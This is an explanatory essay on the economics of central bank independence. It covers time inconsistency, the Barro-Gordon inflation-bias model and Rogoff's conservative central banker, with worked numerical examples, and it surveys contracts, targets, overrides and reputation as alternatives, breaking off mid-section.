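# Central bank independence as delegation to a deliberately biased expert

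## Why a well-meaning government ends up with too much inflation

A central bank is the public institution that controls a country's money supply and, through it, short-term interest rates. When it lowers those rates, households and firms borrow and spend more, which tends to raise employment for a while and to push up prices. In many countries, the bank's officials make these decisions without orders from elected politicians, an arrangement called central bank independence. Part of the case for it dates from 1985, when the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that a society can gain by giving control of money to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

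A principal, meaning whoever hands a decision over, would normally look for a delegate who wants the same things. Here the principal knowingly picks one who does not, and the two continue to disagree after the appointment. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper for a meeting in December 1986, Rogoff used the US Congress as an example. Congress complains that the central banker keeps interest rates too high, sincerely wants lower ones, and reappoints the same person anyway. Rogoff thought both the complaint and the reappointment made sense. The reason lies in what happens when a government that shares the public's aims exactly runs monetary policy itself.

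### Goals and instruments

Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, distinguish goal independence, the freedom to set the final aims of monetary policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. A bank with goal independence could put steady output ahead of steady prices. When they wrote, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government specified its goals but the bank chose how to reach them. A central bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a stated rate would have neither kind of independence.

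Britain's arrangement today resembles New Zealand's. As Taylor explains in *Getting the right directions*, a speech of March 2026, the law makes price stability the aim, the government restates it each year (currently as 2% inflation), and a committee at the Bank of England has to achieve it. Inflation of 3.3% that month triggered an exchange of open letters, in which HM Treasury (2026) repeated that the committee is responsible for returning inflation to 2%. American law is much vaguer. Mishkin (2023) thinks a democratic government should set the objectives where it can, but observes that the Federal Reserve Act is so general that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in effect sets its own. Mishkin also notes that any government can name an inflation target but cannot easily specify how much a miss on inflation should count against a miss on output. Central bank officials have to choose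 that weight themselves, so their own priorities matter even where politicians set the goal.

### Time inconsistency

An unbiased government runs into trouble because people act before it does, based on what they expect it to do. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Suppose that houses there are not worth the combined cost of building and protecting them, so society would prefer that nobody build, but that once the houses stand, protecting them is better than letting them flood. The government announces that it will not build levees. Prospective residents can see that it will change its mind once the houses are finished, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. Nobody has acted foolishly, yet the outcome is the one society wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented it.

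Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out once others have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott define a policy as consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will be made in the same way. A policymaker who chooses this way ignores how tomorrow's policy affects what people do today in anticipation of it. By tomorrow, people have already acted, so that effect no longer bears on the decision. The consistent policy is therefore also the best one only if people's earlier choices do not depend on later policy, or if those choices do not affect welfare.

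Two terms follow from this. Under discretion a policymaker chooses afresh each period; under commitment a rule binds the policymaker in advance.

Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to well-meaning policymakers. Milton Friedman's 1948 case for monetary rules rested on policymakers not knowing when or how strongly their actions will work, but Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers do know. They also assume that everyone agrees on the social objective, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where no group gains at another's expense. The policymaker in the model weighs the whole future at every step, so short-sightedness does not explain the result either.

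Once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everybody use it freely. Few people would base patent policy on that principle, because future inventors would expect the same treatment and have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott objected that economists who understood this about patents still advised governments to respond to inflation and unemployment by doing whatever is best in the current situation.

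### The Barro and Gordon model

Robert Barro and David Gordon developed Kydland and Prescott's inflation example into a theory of why inflation is as high as it is. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked in terms of unemployment; Alesina and Stella (2010), in *The Politics of Monetary Policy*, restate the model in terms of output, which shortens the algebra. It needs two equations. The first describes the economy:

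y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here y is the gap between output and its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that the public expects when it signs its wage contracts. The shock ε is unpredictable, with mean zero and variance σ²; a jump in the price of oil, for example, is a negative ε. Inflation raises output only to the extent that it exceeds expectations, because wages already account for the inflation people expected. If prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more of it.

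The second equation is society's loss function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is:

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

Inflation, π, is measured from whatever low rate society prefers, so its ideal value is zero. Squaring the misses makes large ones disproportionately harmful. The parameter λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. When λ = 1, a one-point miss on output is as bad as a one-point miss on inflation. The parameter k is how far the output target lies above the normal level, and the result depends on k being positive.

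Barro and Gordon argue that society wants more output than the economy normally produces because the normal level is too low. Income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some work that would be worth doing, and Alesina and Stella add that unions hold wages above the level at which everyone could find a job. A government with enough other tools would remove these distortions directly, without using monetary policy. But it has to finance its spending, and Barro and Gordon assume that no feasible tax system removes all the distortions. So k reflects a real loss that the public feels too, and a government that tries to reduce that loss is doing what the public wants.

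A critic can fairly question this assumption. If a central bank aims only for normal output, k is zero and the temptation disappears. Alesina and Stella concede that debating rules or independence then becomes pointless, leaving only the technical problem of finding the best response to shocks. But Barro and Gordon point to government debt as another source of temptation in their companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation cut the real value of the debt by about $10 billion. A government that needs revenue therefore has a reason to create unexpected inflation even if it is content with the level of employment.

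### Solving the model under discretion

The order of moves is what produces the result. The public forms πᵉ and fixes wages. Then the shock ε arrives. The policymaker sees it and chooses π, and output follows from the first equation. By the time the policymaker acts, πᵉ is a fact about the past. Substituting the output equation into the loss function gives

L = ½[π² + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k)²]

and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero, with πᵉ and ε held fixed, gives the policymaker's best choice:

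π = [λ/(1 + λ)](πᵉ + k − ε)

With λ = 1, k = 2 and no shocks, the formula becomes π = ½(πᵉ + 2). If the public expects zero inflation, the policymaker chooses 1, so a public that understands the policymaker's position will not expect zero. If people expect 1, they get 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, they get 1.75. The policymaker chooses what they expected only when they expect 2.

The general solution comes from requiring that expectations be right on average. Taking the average of both sides, with ε averaging zero, yields πᵉ = λk. Putting this back gives the outcome under discretion:

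π = λk − [λ/(1 + λ)]ε

y = ε/(1 + λ)

Average inflation is λk, and average output is zero, its normal level. This λk is the inflation bias, the extra average inflation that results when a government cannot bind itself and the public foresees what it will do. The government's attempt to raise output leaves society with higher inflation and no extra output on average.

When inflation is zero, a small increase does almost no harm, because the harm depends on the square of inflation and the square of a small number is tiny. The extra output is worth having as long as k is positive, so a policymaker who is free to choose will never stop at zero. As expected inflation rises, each further increase in inflation does more harm, and the process ends when that harm equals the benefit of a further surprise.

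The bias also grows with λ, so a government that cares more about jobs gets more inflation but, on average, no more jobs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences highlights this as a striking result in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). If the government can commit to its policy in advance, average inflation is zero whatever the value of λ.

Kydland and Prescott note that if the public can predict policy even partly, that is enough to undermine a policy that treats expectations as given. The exact figure of λk, however, depends on expectations being right on average.

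### Why a promise fails and a binding rule works

Suppose the government in the example promises zero inflation. The losses, still with λ = 1, k = 2 and no shock, are these:

| Situation | Expected inflation πᵉ | Actual inflation π | Output y | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A binding rule holds inflation at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
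| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The public expects 2 and the government delivers zero anyway | 2 | 0 | −2 | 8 |

Barro and Gordon use a slightly different loss function but rank the top three outcomes in the same order. Breaking a believed promise is the best outcome for the public as well as the government, which is why the public cannot believe the promise. An announcement does not change the choice the government will face once wages are fixed. Everybody can work out in advance what it will choose, so expectations go to 2 whatever ministers have said.

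The bottom row of the table shows why good intentions do not help either. Once people expect inflation of 2, a government that insists on zero causes a recession and doubles the loss. Given those expectations, 2 is the government's best choice. Barro and Gordon compare urging such a government to keep prices stable with telling a firm to produce more from the same inputs.

A binding rule works because it stops the policymaker from raising average inflation above zero after the public has formed its expectations. The public can then safely expect zero average inflation, without any loss of output. The best rule sets π = −[λ/(1 + λ)]ε, which removes the average inflation of λk but keeps the response to shocks, so output varies exactly as much as under discretion. Society's average loss falls by ½(λk)², or 2 in the example, which is the loss caused by being unable to commit.

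The account fits the 1970s reasonably well. Governments and central banks kept declaring that inflation would come down, but it stayed high. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Kydland and Prescott with explaining this pattern. Barro and Gordon pointed out that the normal rate of US unemployment had risen significantly over the previous ten to fifteen years. In their model, a higher normal rate widens the gap between normal and desired unemployment, which raises inflation. But the decade also brought two large oil shocks and a worldwide slowdown in productivity, so the fit is only suggestive.

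In principle, a rule could solve the problem without an independent central banker. Neither founding paper was written with one in mind, as the Bundesbank's president, Nagel (2026), acknowledges in *Central bank independence*, and Debelle and Fischer remark that a technical institute could carry out a rule. But a good rule is hard to write. The ideal rule tells the policymaker how to respond to every shock, and Rogoff doubted that legislators could foresee them all. A vague clause for emergencies invites abuse, and a very detailed law is hard for outsiders to police. Alesina and Stella add that when the public cannot observe ε, it cannot tell a justified burst of inflation from a broken rule. This also makes a government's concern for its reputation less likely to keep it honest.

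Legislators can write, and the public can check, only a cruder rule, such as zero inflation in all circumstances. Under that rule, output absorbs the full effect of every shock. With λ = 1, a shock that lowers output by 2 points under the rigid rule lowers it by only 1 under discretion, but adds a point of inflation that year. The rigid rule produces a lower average loss than discretion as long as σ² is below (1 + λ)k². In the example this threshold is 8, which corresponds to typical shocks of a little under 3 points of output. If shocks are larger than that, society does better under discretion, despite the inflation bias. Rogoff proposed a compromise, which was to appoint someone with a lower λ than the public's and let that person decide how to respond to shocks.

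## How biased should the delegate be? Rogoff's conservative central banker

A delegate with a lower λ than the public's produces less inflation on average but does less to protect output when a shock hits. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, worked out how much output stability a society should give up for lower inflation. He concluded that the ideal delegate places a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

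Economists call this delegate a conservative central banker, meaning someone who shares the public's aims but puts more weight on low inflation, relative to output, than the public does. "Conservative" here does not refer to party politics.

### What a smaller output weight does

The model from the previous section needs only one change. The public still judges outcomes by L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²], but the delegate minimises the same formula with a smaller output weight, λ′, in place of λ. The order of moves stays as it was, and the public knows λ′ when it forms its expectations. The outcome is therefore the one under discretion, with λ′ in place of λ:

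π = λ′k − [λ′/(1 + λ′)]ε

y = ε/(1 + λ′)

Average inflation falls from λk to λ′k. Average output stays at its normal level, but output varies more. In response to the earlier shock of 2 points, a policymaker with the public's own weight of λ = 1 splits the effect evenly between lower output and higher inflation. A delegate with λ′ = 0.25 accepts only 0.4 points of extra inflation, and output falls by 1.6. The public would have preferred the even split. The harm done because a biased delegate responds too little to shocks is called the stabilisation cost.

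### The best weight

The principal chooses λ′ to make the public's average loss as small as possible, and measures that loss with the public's λ. Putting the two equations above into the public's loss function and averaging over all shocks gives

E[L] = ½[λ′²k² + λk² + σ²(λ′² + λ)/(1 + λ′)²]

The trade-off is easier to see after some rearranging:

E[L] = C + ½(λ′k)² + ½σ²(λ − λ′)²/[(1 + λ)(1 + λ′)²]

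Here C is the average loss under full commitment, which is the best that monetary policy can do. The second term is the loss from average inflation, and it shrinks as λ′ falls. The third is the stabilisation cost, which is zero when the delegate has the public's own weight and grows as the two move apart. Setting the derivative with respect to λ′ to zero gives the condition for the best delegate:

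λ′k²(1 + λ′)³ = σ²(λ − λ′)

At λ′ = 0 the left side is zero and the right side is positive. At λ′ = λ the left side is positive and the right side is zero. The left side rises with λ′ and the right side falls, so they are equal at exactly one point, between 0 and λ. The best delegate therefore cares about output, but less than the public does. The condition is awkward to solve by hand because it involves the fourth power of λ′. Rogoff proved that the best extra weight on inflation is positive and finite, but gave no formula for it. *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff (1985) model* (Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling, 1995) later supplied one.

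Because losses are quadratic, the principal should always choose a delegate whose weight is below the public's but above zero. A delegate with the public's own weight already responds to shocks exactly as the public would wish, so a slightly different response does almost no harm. Average inflation starts well above its ideal level, so even a small reduction helps a good deal. With λ = 1, k = 2 and σ² = 4, lowering λ′ from 1 to 0.9 cuts the loss from average inflation by 0.38 and adds less than 0.003 to the loss from poorer stabilisation. The reverse is true near zero, where lowering λ′ from 0.1 to 0 cuts the inflation loss by only 0.02, because little inflation is left to remove, and adds 0.33 to the stabilisation loss.

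### The worked example, and the zealot

The most extreme delegate is a zealot, who cares about only one aim. Here, the zealot is a central banker with λ′ = 0, who holds inflation at zero whatever happens to output. The table gives the public's average loss for λ = 1 and k = 2 with small, medium and large shocks.

| Variance of shocks σ² | Best weight λ′ | Loss with no bias | Loss with the best bias | Loss with a zealot | Loss under full commitment |
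|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 4.25 | 2.43 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 5.0 | 3.47 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 8.0 | 6.94 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

In the middle row, the best delegate lowers average inflation from 2 to about 0.6 but raises the standard deviation of output from 1 to about 1.5. The inability to commit raises the public's loss by 2 in every row, which is the difference between no bias and full commitment. The best delegate removes about nine tenths of that extra loss when shocks are small, three quarters when they are medium, and only half when they are large.

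A zealot produces the same outcomes as the rigid zero-inflation rule in the previous section, so the same threshold applies. Once σ² exceeds 8 in this example, the public does better with no biased delegate than with a zealot. In the bottom row, the zealot eliminates the inflation bias but still leaves the public worse off by 2, because very large shocks hit output in full. When shocks are small, a zealot does almost as well as the ideal delegate, and a principal could reasonably prefer one because it is easy to check that inflation is always zero.

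Rogoff gave war as an example of the danger. A country that suddenly needs revenue for its defence could raise some of it through a burst of inflation that reduces the real value of its debts. A central bank that cares only about inflation would refuse to allow this, which could do the country great harm. Debelle and Fischer conclude more generally that a central bank can be too independent for society's good, where independence is measured by the weight the bank gives to inflation.

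The principal will not know λ′ to two decimal places. In the middle row this hardly matters, because any weight between about 0.15 and 0.5 keeps the loss within 0.15 of the minimum. A delegate with some bias, but less than the ideal, is always better than an unbiased one, while a delegate with more bias than the ideal can be worse. With σ² = 16, this happens when λ′ is below about 0.18. A principal who is unsure how large the shocks will be therefore has a reason to choose the less biased of two candidates.

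### What should make the bias larger or smaller

Dividing the condition for the best delegate by σ²λ′ turns it into a statement about how far apart the two weights should be:

λ/λ′ = 1 + (k²/σ²)(1 + λ′)³

The ratio λ/λ′ is how many times more weight the delegate puts on inflation, relative to output, than the public does. It is about 3.2 in the middle row of the table and about 1.9 in the bottom row. The ideal bias depends on the size of the temptation, k, relative to the size of the shocks. The larger the shocks, the smaller the bias should be. If there were no shocks, the ideal delegate would care only about inflation.

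Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, explain the rule as a balance between credibility and flexibility. A more unstable economy has a greater need for active policy, so the balance should shift towards flexibility. A higher normal rate of unemployment makes surprise inflation more tempting, so the balance should shift towards credibility. In the model in *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995), a country should choose a less conservative central bank if it trades more or if its real exchange rate varies more.

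Eijffinger and Hoeberichts conclude that a public more concerned about unemployment needs a more conservative central bank, but Debelle and Fischer conclude that the best bank's aversion to inflation falls as society's weight on output rises. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the first pair measures the bank's conservatism relative to the public's, while the second measures it in absolute terms. If λ doubles from 1 to 2 in the example, with k = 2 and σ² = 4, the best λ′ rises from 0.31 to about 0.48, so the public should appoint someone who cares more about output than before. But that delegate should also be further from the public's own view, with λ/λ′ rising from 3.2 to 4.2, because a public that cares more about output faces a worse inflation bias.

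The ideal bias also depends on how much control the delegate has. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts assume that actual policy minimises a weighted average of the bank's loss function and society's, and they call the bank's share in that average its independence. The outcome then depends only on the product of the bank's independence and its extra weight on inflation. The ideal delegate in the middle row gives inflation an extra weight of about 2.2, on top of the public's weight of 1. If the government has half the control over policy, the bank needs an extra weight of about 4.5 to produce the same outcome. A principal who keeps some influence should therefore pick a more extreme delegate than one who hands over full control.

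The evidence for these rules is thin. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts tested them on nineteen industrial countries between 1960 and 1993, using indices of each central bank's legal independence. They examined four influences, including the variance of shocks, and only the benefit from surprise inflation had a statistically significant effect. Central bank laws rarely change, so they may be a poor guide to what a country would choose if it could start afresh. Still, the advice to reduce the bias when shocks are large rests much more on the model than on observed patterns.

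Bias can also do harm that does not come from shocks. Governments earn revenue by creating money, and a conservative central bank reduces that revenue. In a model that includes taxes and public spending, Debelle and Fischer found that the government then raises other taxes, which discourage work and lower output. Even a bank that brought inflation to zero would not necessarily leave society better off. Rogoff likewise argued that constitutional limits on money creation might lead a government to raise tariffs. A principal who judges the delegate only by the harm the delegate controls will miss the harm that the delegate's bias causes elsewhere.

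### What the model takes for granted

The delegate and the public accept the same equation for output, see the same shocks and know the same k. They differ only in how much weight they give to each aim. This is weight bias, which means that the delegate cares more about a harm than the public does. A delegate with belief bias thinks the harm more probable than the public does and may therefore misjudge the situation, a case Rogoff's calculation does not cover. The principal can work out how a delegate with a known λ′ will respond to any shock, and can calculate the resulting loss, only because they agree about how the economy works.

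The model also requires the appointment to last. In the example with σ² = 4, the public expects inflation of about 0.6 because it knows the delegate will be in charge. If no shock arrives, the delegate delivers 0.6. But once workers have signed their contracts, the public would prefer inflation of about 1.3, which would raise output and do little harm. If the government could dismiss the delegate then, it would want to, and the public would benefit that year. But people would foresee the dismissal when they negotiated their wages, so they would expect inflation of 2 again, and the appointment would have achieved nothing. In the Mercatus Center interview *Carola Binder on Political Pressure and the Twin Deficits of Central Banking*, Binder, an economist, infers from Rogoff's argument that central banks are unpopular by design.

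Rogoff's argument does not require a permanent appointment. If surprise inflation affects output only for a short time, a series of short commitments can provide much of the benefit of a permanent one, and the legislature can keep the power to revoke the bank's charter so long as using it takes time. In the United States, committee hearings and debate cause such delays. Rogoff took seriously the view that a government would in practice overrule any central bank that acted against its interests, and admitted that the theory of legislative delay was incomplete. Someone who gains from the delay has to cause it. Unexpected inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so a proposal to reverse the bank's decision would normally face opponents with a reason to stall.

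Rogoff also assumes that the public knows λ′. Matthew Canzoneri objected that nobody can be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff replied that the principal needs only to sort candidates into groups that are more or less likely to be conservative, using evidence such as their career, their past statements and whether their friends are bankers. Milton Friedman had worried about this sort of selection in 1962. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* (Bibow 2001) recounts his fear that an independent central bank would make policy depend on accidents of personality and would be too open to the point of view of bankers. Friedman thus saw closeness to bankers, which Rogoff counted as a useful signal, as part of the problem. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since friendship with bankers may indicate both a dislike of inflation and a sympathy for banks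 on other matters, which the public has no reason to want.

### Is there an inflation bias to correct?

The most direct challenge to Rogoff is that sensible central bankers do not behave like the policymaker in his model. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a central bank can avoid the inflation bias without any device to bind it. Average inflation and the response to shocks are separate choices, so a bank that understands that surprises fail on average can keep average inflation low and still respond fully to each shock. It need not give up flexibility for commitment. McCallum repeated the argument in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, along with a separate objection that delegation only moves the commitment problem from the bank to the government.

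Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had not met the temptation the theory describes in his own experience. He thought a central bank could simply aim for the normal level of output, and noted that central banks had brought down the high inflation of the 1970s without special contracts or rules.

If these critics are right, appointing a conservative delegate does harm. In the model, aiming for normal output means setting k to zero, and the best delegate then has λ′ = λ, or no bias. With σ² = 4, appointing someone with λ′ = 0.31 would then raise the public's average loss by about 0.28 with no offsetting benefit, and appointing a zealot would raise it by 1. So a principal should establish that the temptation exists before choosing a biased delegate.

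One reply is that an official who ignores k does not share the public's aims. For Barro and Gordon, k stands for a real loss that the public wants reduced, and a central banker who aims only for normal output does not try to reduce it. This official is also a biased delegate, but one who differs from the public in target rather than weight, and is a better delegate than Rogoff's. The official produces zero average inflation and responds to shocks as the public would want, so the average loss is 3.0 instead of 3.47. On this reading, Blinder's experience suggests that training and professional habit may already supply central banks with usefully biased officials. It does not show that a government would do as well by following the public's wishes exactly.

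A second reply is that an official who understands that inflation surprises fail on average can still gain from a small one once wages are fixed. Concern for reputation might prevent this, but Rogoff considered reputation fragile. Whether it works depends on what the public believes, and the same model usually permits several outcomes, including one in which the bank never acquires a good reputation. The fall in inflation after the 1970s fits both accounts, since either unusually conservative officials or ordinary ones who had learned from that decade could have brought it about.

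Rogoff returned to the question with three co-authors in *Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, 2025). They study a central bank that does what is best for society at every date, using the kind of detailed model that central banks use. Firms in the model have some monopoly power, so they produce and hire too little, and only some of them can change their prices at any one time. The bank is tempted to correct the shortfall in output by cutting interest rates. Firms that can change their prices expect this and raise them in advance. The resulting spread of prices across firms misallocates labour, and inflation settles only when that waste is large enough to make another cut pointless. Long-run inflation is positive, whereas it would be zero if the bank could commit to its policy in advance, and the loss compared with a binding inflation target is large.

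Afrouzi and colleagues show that the inflation bias is not a quirk of a two-equation model. Their result does not refute McCallum or Blinder, because they assume that the bank chooses policy afresh at every date to serve the public's aims, and McCallum and Blinder deny that real central banks behave like that. The model is better evidence about what an unbiased delegate would do than about what existing central bankers do.

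Bibow goes further than either critic and calls time inconsistency a non-issue in real monetary policy. Bibow points out that before the 1970s, economists who favoured discretion meant a systematic response to changing conditions by reasonably competent and honest officials, and had no interest in surprising the public. Bibow also complains that, in practice, the theory encouraged governments to make central banks as independent as possible. Rogoff's model does not support that policy, because its central result is that a delegate can be too conservative.

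McCallum still saw a case for insulating monetary policy from politics. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), he traced an inflationary bias to two other sources, the delays with which monetary policy works and the impatience of policymakers. If extra output arrives soon and the inflation comes later, a short-sighted official will stimulate the economy too much, even without wanting to fool wage-setters. The cure would be a delegate who is more patient than the politicians, though not necessarily one who cares less about output. Rogoff had also valued patience, because a central banker who gives weight to the future has more reason to protect a reputation, and he suggested long terms of office as one way to encourage it.

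A principal therefore has to diagnose the temptation before choosing the bias. If it comes from impatience, a delegate with a longer horizon addresses it directly. If it comes from an output target that is too high, a lower target would in principle remove the inflation bias without worsening stabilisation, and Carl Walsh and Lars Svensson later proposed contracts and targets that aim to do this. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, consider wage-setters who learn something about a shock before they set wages, so that the inflation bias varies from one period to the next. If the government cannot adjust the delegate's instructions to every change in the bias, appointing someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does can still improve on contracts and targets alone.

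## Contracts, targets and overrides as alternatives to a biased delegate

In the running example (λ = 1, k = 2, σ² = 4), Rogoff's best delegate leaves the public with an average loss of 3.47, compared with 3.0 under full commitment. About 0.19 of the difference comes from the remaining inflation bias, and 0.28 from the delegate doing too little to stabilise output. Economists soon looked for ways to avoid both losses. Most of their proposals use a delegate who shares the public's aims and change what that delegate gains or loses from inflation.

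### A penalty for each point of inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treated the central banker as an employee whose pay depends on inflation. The delegate has the public's own weight λ but also loses an amount t for every point of inflation, and so minimises L + tπ. Taking expectations and the shock as given, the delegate's best choice is

π = [λ(πᵉ + k − ε) − t]/(1 + λ)

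Averaging both sides gives πᵉ = λk − t. A penalty of t = λk therefore brings average inflation to zero and leaves the ideal rule, π = −[λ/(1 + λ)]ε. In the example, the penalty is 2 per point, and the public's average loss falls to 3.0.

A delegate who acts after wages are set ignores the harm that expected inflation does, and the penalty is sized to match that harm. For any given rate of actual inflation, one more point of expected inflation lowers output by a point. Because output is on average k short of its target, this raises the public's loss by λk on average. The penalty works like a pollution tax, which charges a factory for the harm its smoke does.

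The same penalty works for every shock, so nobody has to list the possible shocks in advance. After a shock of −2, the delegate lets inflation rise to 1 and pays 2, and after a shock of +2, inflation falls to −1 and the delegate receives 2. The payments average zero. Walsh showed that the contract still works when the central bank has private information about the economy.

The penalty does not work with a biased delegate, as Walsh (1995) emphasised in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*. A zealot does not want to raise output, so there is no temptation for the penalty to cancel. If charged 2 per point of inflation, a zealot would hold inflation at −2 in all circumstances, and the public's average loss would be 6.0, compared with 5.0 under discretion. A smaller penalty would cure the deflation, but the zealot would still not respond to shocks. Correcting that failure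 would take a more complicated contract that also rewards the delegate for steadying output.

### A target set too low on purpose

Governments rarely pay officials by results, but they often give them targets. Suppose the delegate has the public's weight on output but aims for inflation of π* instead of zero, and so minimises ½[(π − π*)² + λ(y − k)²]. If π* = −2, the inflation term expands to

½(π + 2)² = ½π² + 2π + 2

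The last term is constant, so it affects no decision. The rest is the public's dislike of inflation plus Walsh's penalty of 2 per point, so the delegate behaves as it does under the contract and the loss is again 3.0.

Svensson (1995), *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, shows that the right target is the socially best inflation rate minus the inflation bias. If the best rate were 2% and the bias were 2 percentage points, the government would set a target of 0% and inflation would average 2%. The delegate would overshoot its target on average, and people might reasonably stop believing in the target. Svensson accepted that such a target could have imperfect credibility, but thought it would be much easier to introduce than a contract.

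*Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, finds that a Walsh contract serves the public better than a target when the government is unsure what the delegate wants, because this uncertainty adds more to the variance of inflation under a target. In the example, suppose the delegate cares about output as much as the public does but dislikes inflation twice as much as the government thought. Under the contract's penalty, average inflation is still zero. Under a target of −2, the delegate pursues the target twice as hard, so average inflation falls to −1.

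### A power to override

Another approach keeps the conservative delegate but limits the damage in a crisis. In Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the government can dismiss or overrule the delegate after seeing the shock, at a fixed cost c.

With λ = 1, overruling the delegate reduces the public's loss by the square of the gap between the government's preferred inflation rate and the rate the delegate has chosen. The government therefore tolerates any gap up to √c, where c is the cost of overruling. A delegate who knows this sets the rate they prefer when the gap is within that limit. When a shock would make the gap larger, the delegate moves towards the government's preferred rate just far enough to avoid being overruled.

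Suppose a delegate has λ′ = 0.25, shocks are normally distributed, and an override adds 2.25 to the government's loss, so the government tolerates a gap of up to 1.5 points between the inflation it wants and the inflation the delegate chooses. After a shock of −2, the government wants inflation of about 2.3 and the delegate chooses 0.9, which is close enough that the government does not override. After a shock of −6, the government wants 4.3 and the delegate would prefer 1.7, but chooses 2.8 to avoid an override, which makes the fall in output about a point smaller. The delegate has to give way like this in roughly one year in nine. The public foresees this, so average inflation rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54, but the average loss still falls from 3.49 to 3.44.

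An override also makes an extreme delegate safer to appoint. The public's loss is 4.0 under an unchecked zealot and about 3.37 under one whom the government can overrule at a cost of 1. The zealot who can be overruled gives way in three years out of five, so an observer might not realise that the delegate is a zealot.

In the model the government never overrules the delegate, because the delegate always concedes just enough to avoid it. The size of the penalty for overruling still matters a great deal. If there were no penalty, the delegate would have to do what the government wanted every time, and the inflation bias would return in full. The delegate would behave like Rogoff's if the penalty were prohibitive.

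A government that creates a central bank can also abolish it. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) argues that the prospect of punishment by other people deters the government from interfering. Voters may turn against it, wage-setters may demand higher wages, and investors may move their money abroad. Voters notice when a government sacks a central banker, but few can tell whether a crisis justified it. Specialists can tell, but there are too few of them to swing an election. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money stock every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained the misses to an expert audience, and its reputation did not suffer. The ideal audience for an override would have the voters' power and the specialists' understanding, but Lohmann thinks governments can only approximate it by combining several audiences.

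Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that a government could choose both the delegate's preferences and the cost of an override as precisely as Lohmann's result requires. The public must also believe that the government will step in during a crisis and only then, although nobody can define a crisis exactly.

### Reputation alone

Barro and Gordon examined whether a government could do without any of these devices. In their repeated game, the public trusts the policymaker as long as last year's inflation matched what the public expected. After a breach, the public expects the discretionary rate for one year and then trusts the policymaker again.

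In the example without shocks, breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces this year's loss from 2 to 1 but raises next year's from 2 to 4. A policymaker who gives next year's loss at least half the weight of this year's will keep the promise. If the weight is only a quarter, the policymaker will break it, and the lowest inflation rate they can credibly promise is about 0.67. Reputation is less effective in Barro and Gordon's own version, because the benefit from a surprise does not diminish as the surprise grows. In that version, a policymaker who discounts the future at all cannot credibly promise zero inflation.

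Impatience is therefore one way for reputation to fail, and Barro and Gordon expected it to matter most in wartime. Reputation also fails when the policymaker's final year is known. In that year, the policymaker has no reputation left to protect, so the public expects the discretionary rate regardless of what came before. This means cheating in the previous year goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Trust must also take time to recover, because a policymaker who could restore it at once would lose nothing by cheating. The theory does not determine how long the public will withhold its trust, and different lengths of time produce different inflation rates. If people cannot distinguish the policymaker's choices from bad luck, they will sometimes punish a policymaker who has kept the promise.

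Maintaining a reputation can require sacrifices even when it works. In a version of the model where surprise inflation is worth more in some years than in others, the best policy keeps inflation in calm years lower than people expect. This reduces output somewhat, but it keeps expectations low enough for the policymaker to inflate in an emergency.

Mihov and Sibert use a committee to get around the problem of the last term. Two members serve overlapping two-period terms. Some candidates are "hawks", who always vote for zero inflation, and the rest are "doves", who want what is best for society. The public cannot tell them apart. A new dove gains by voting like a hawk, because when expected inflation is lower, a later surprise takes less inflation. That gain outweighs the benefit of responding to a shock only when the shock is small. The committee thus behaves rather like Lohmann's delegate,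 without any threat from the government. In their calculations it does better than either a zero-inflation rule or discretion for a wide range of shocks and mixtures of candidates. But doves hold back only if there are some hawks to imitate, so the scheme still needs some biased candidates.

### Why some bias can still help

A penalty brings the example's loss down to 3.0, which seems to make bias redundant there. Bias still helps in Herrendorf and Lockwood's model, where wage-setters learn part of the shock before they sign their contracts.

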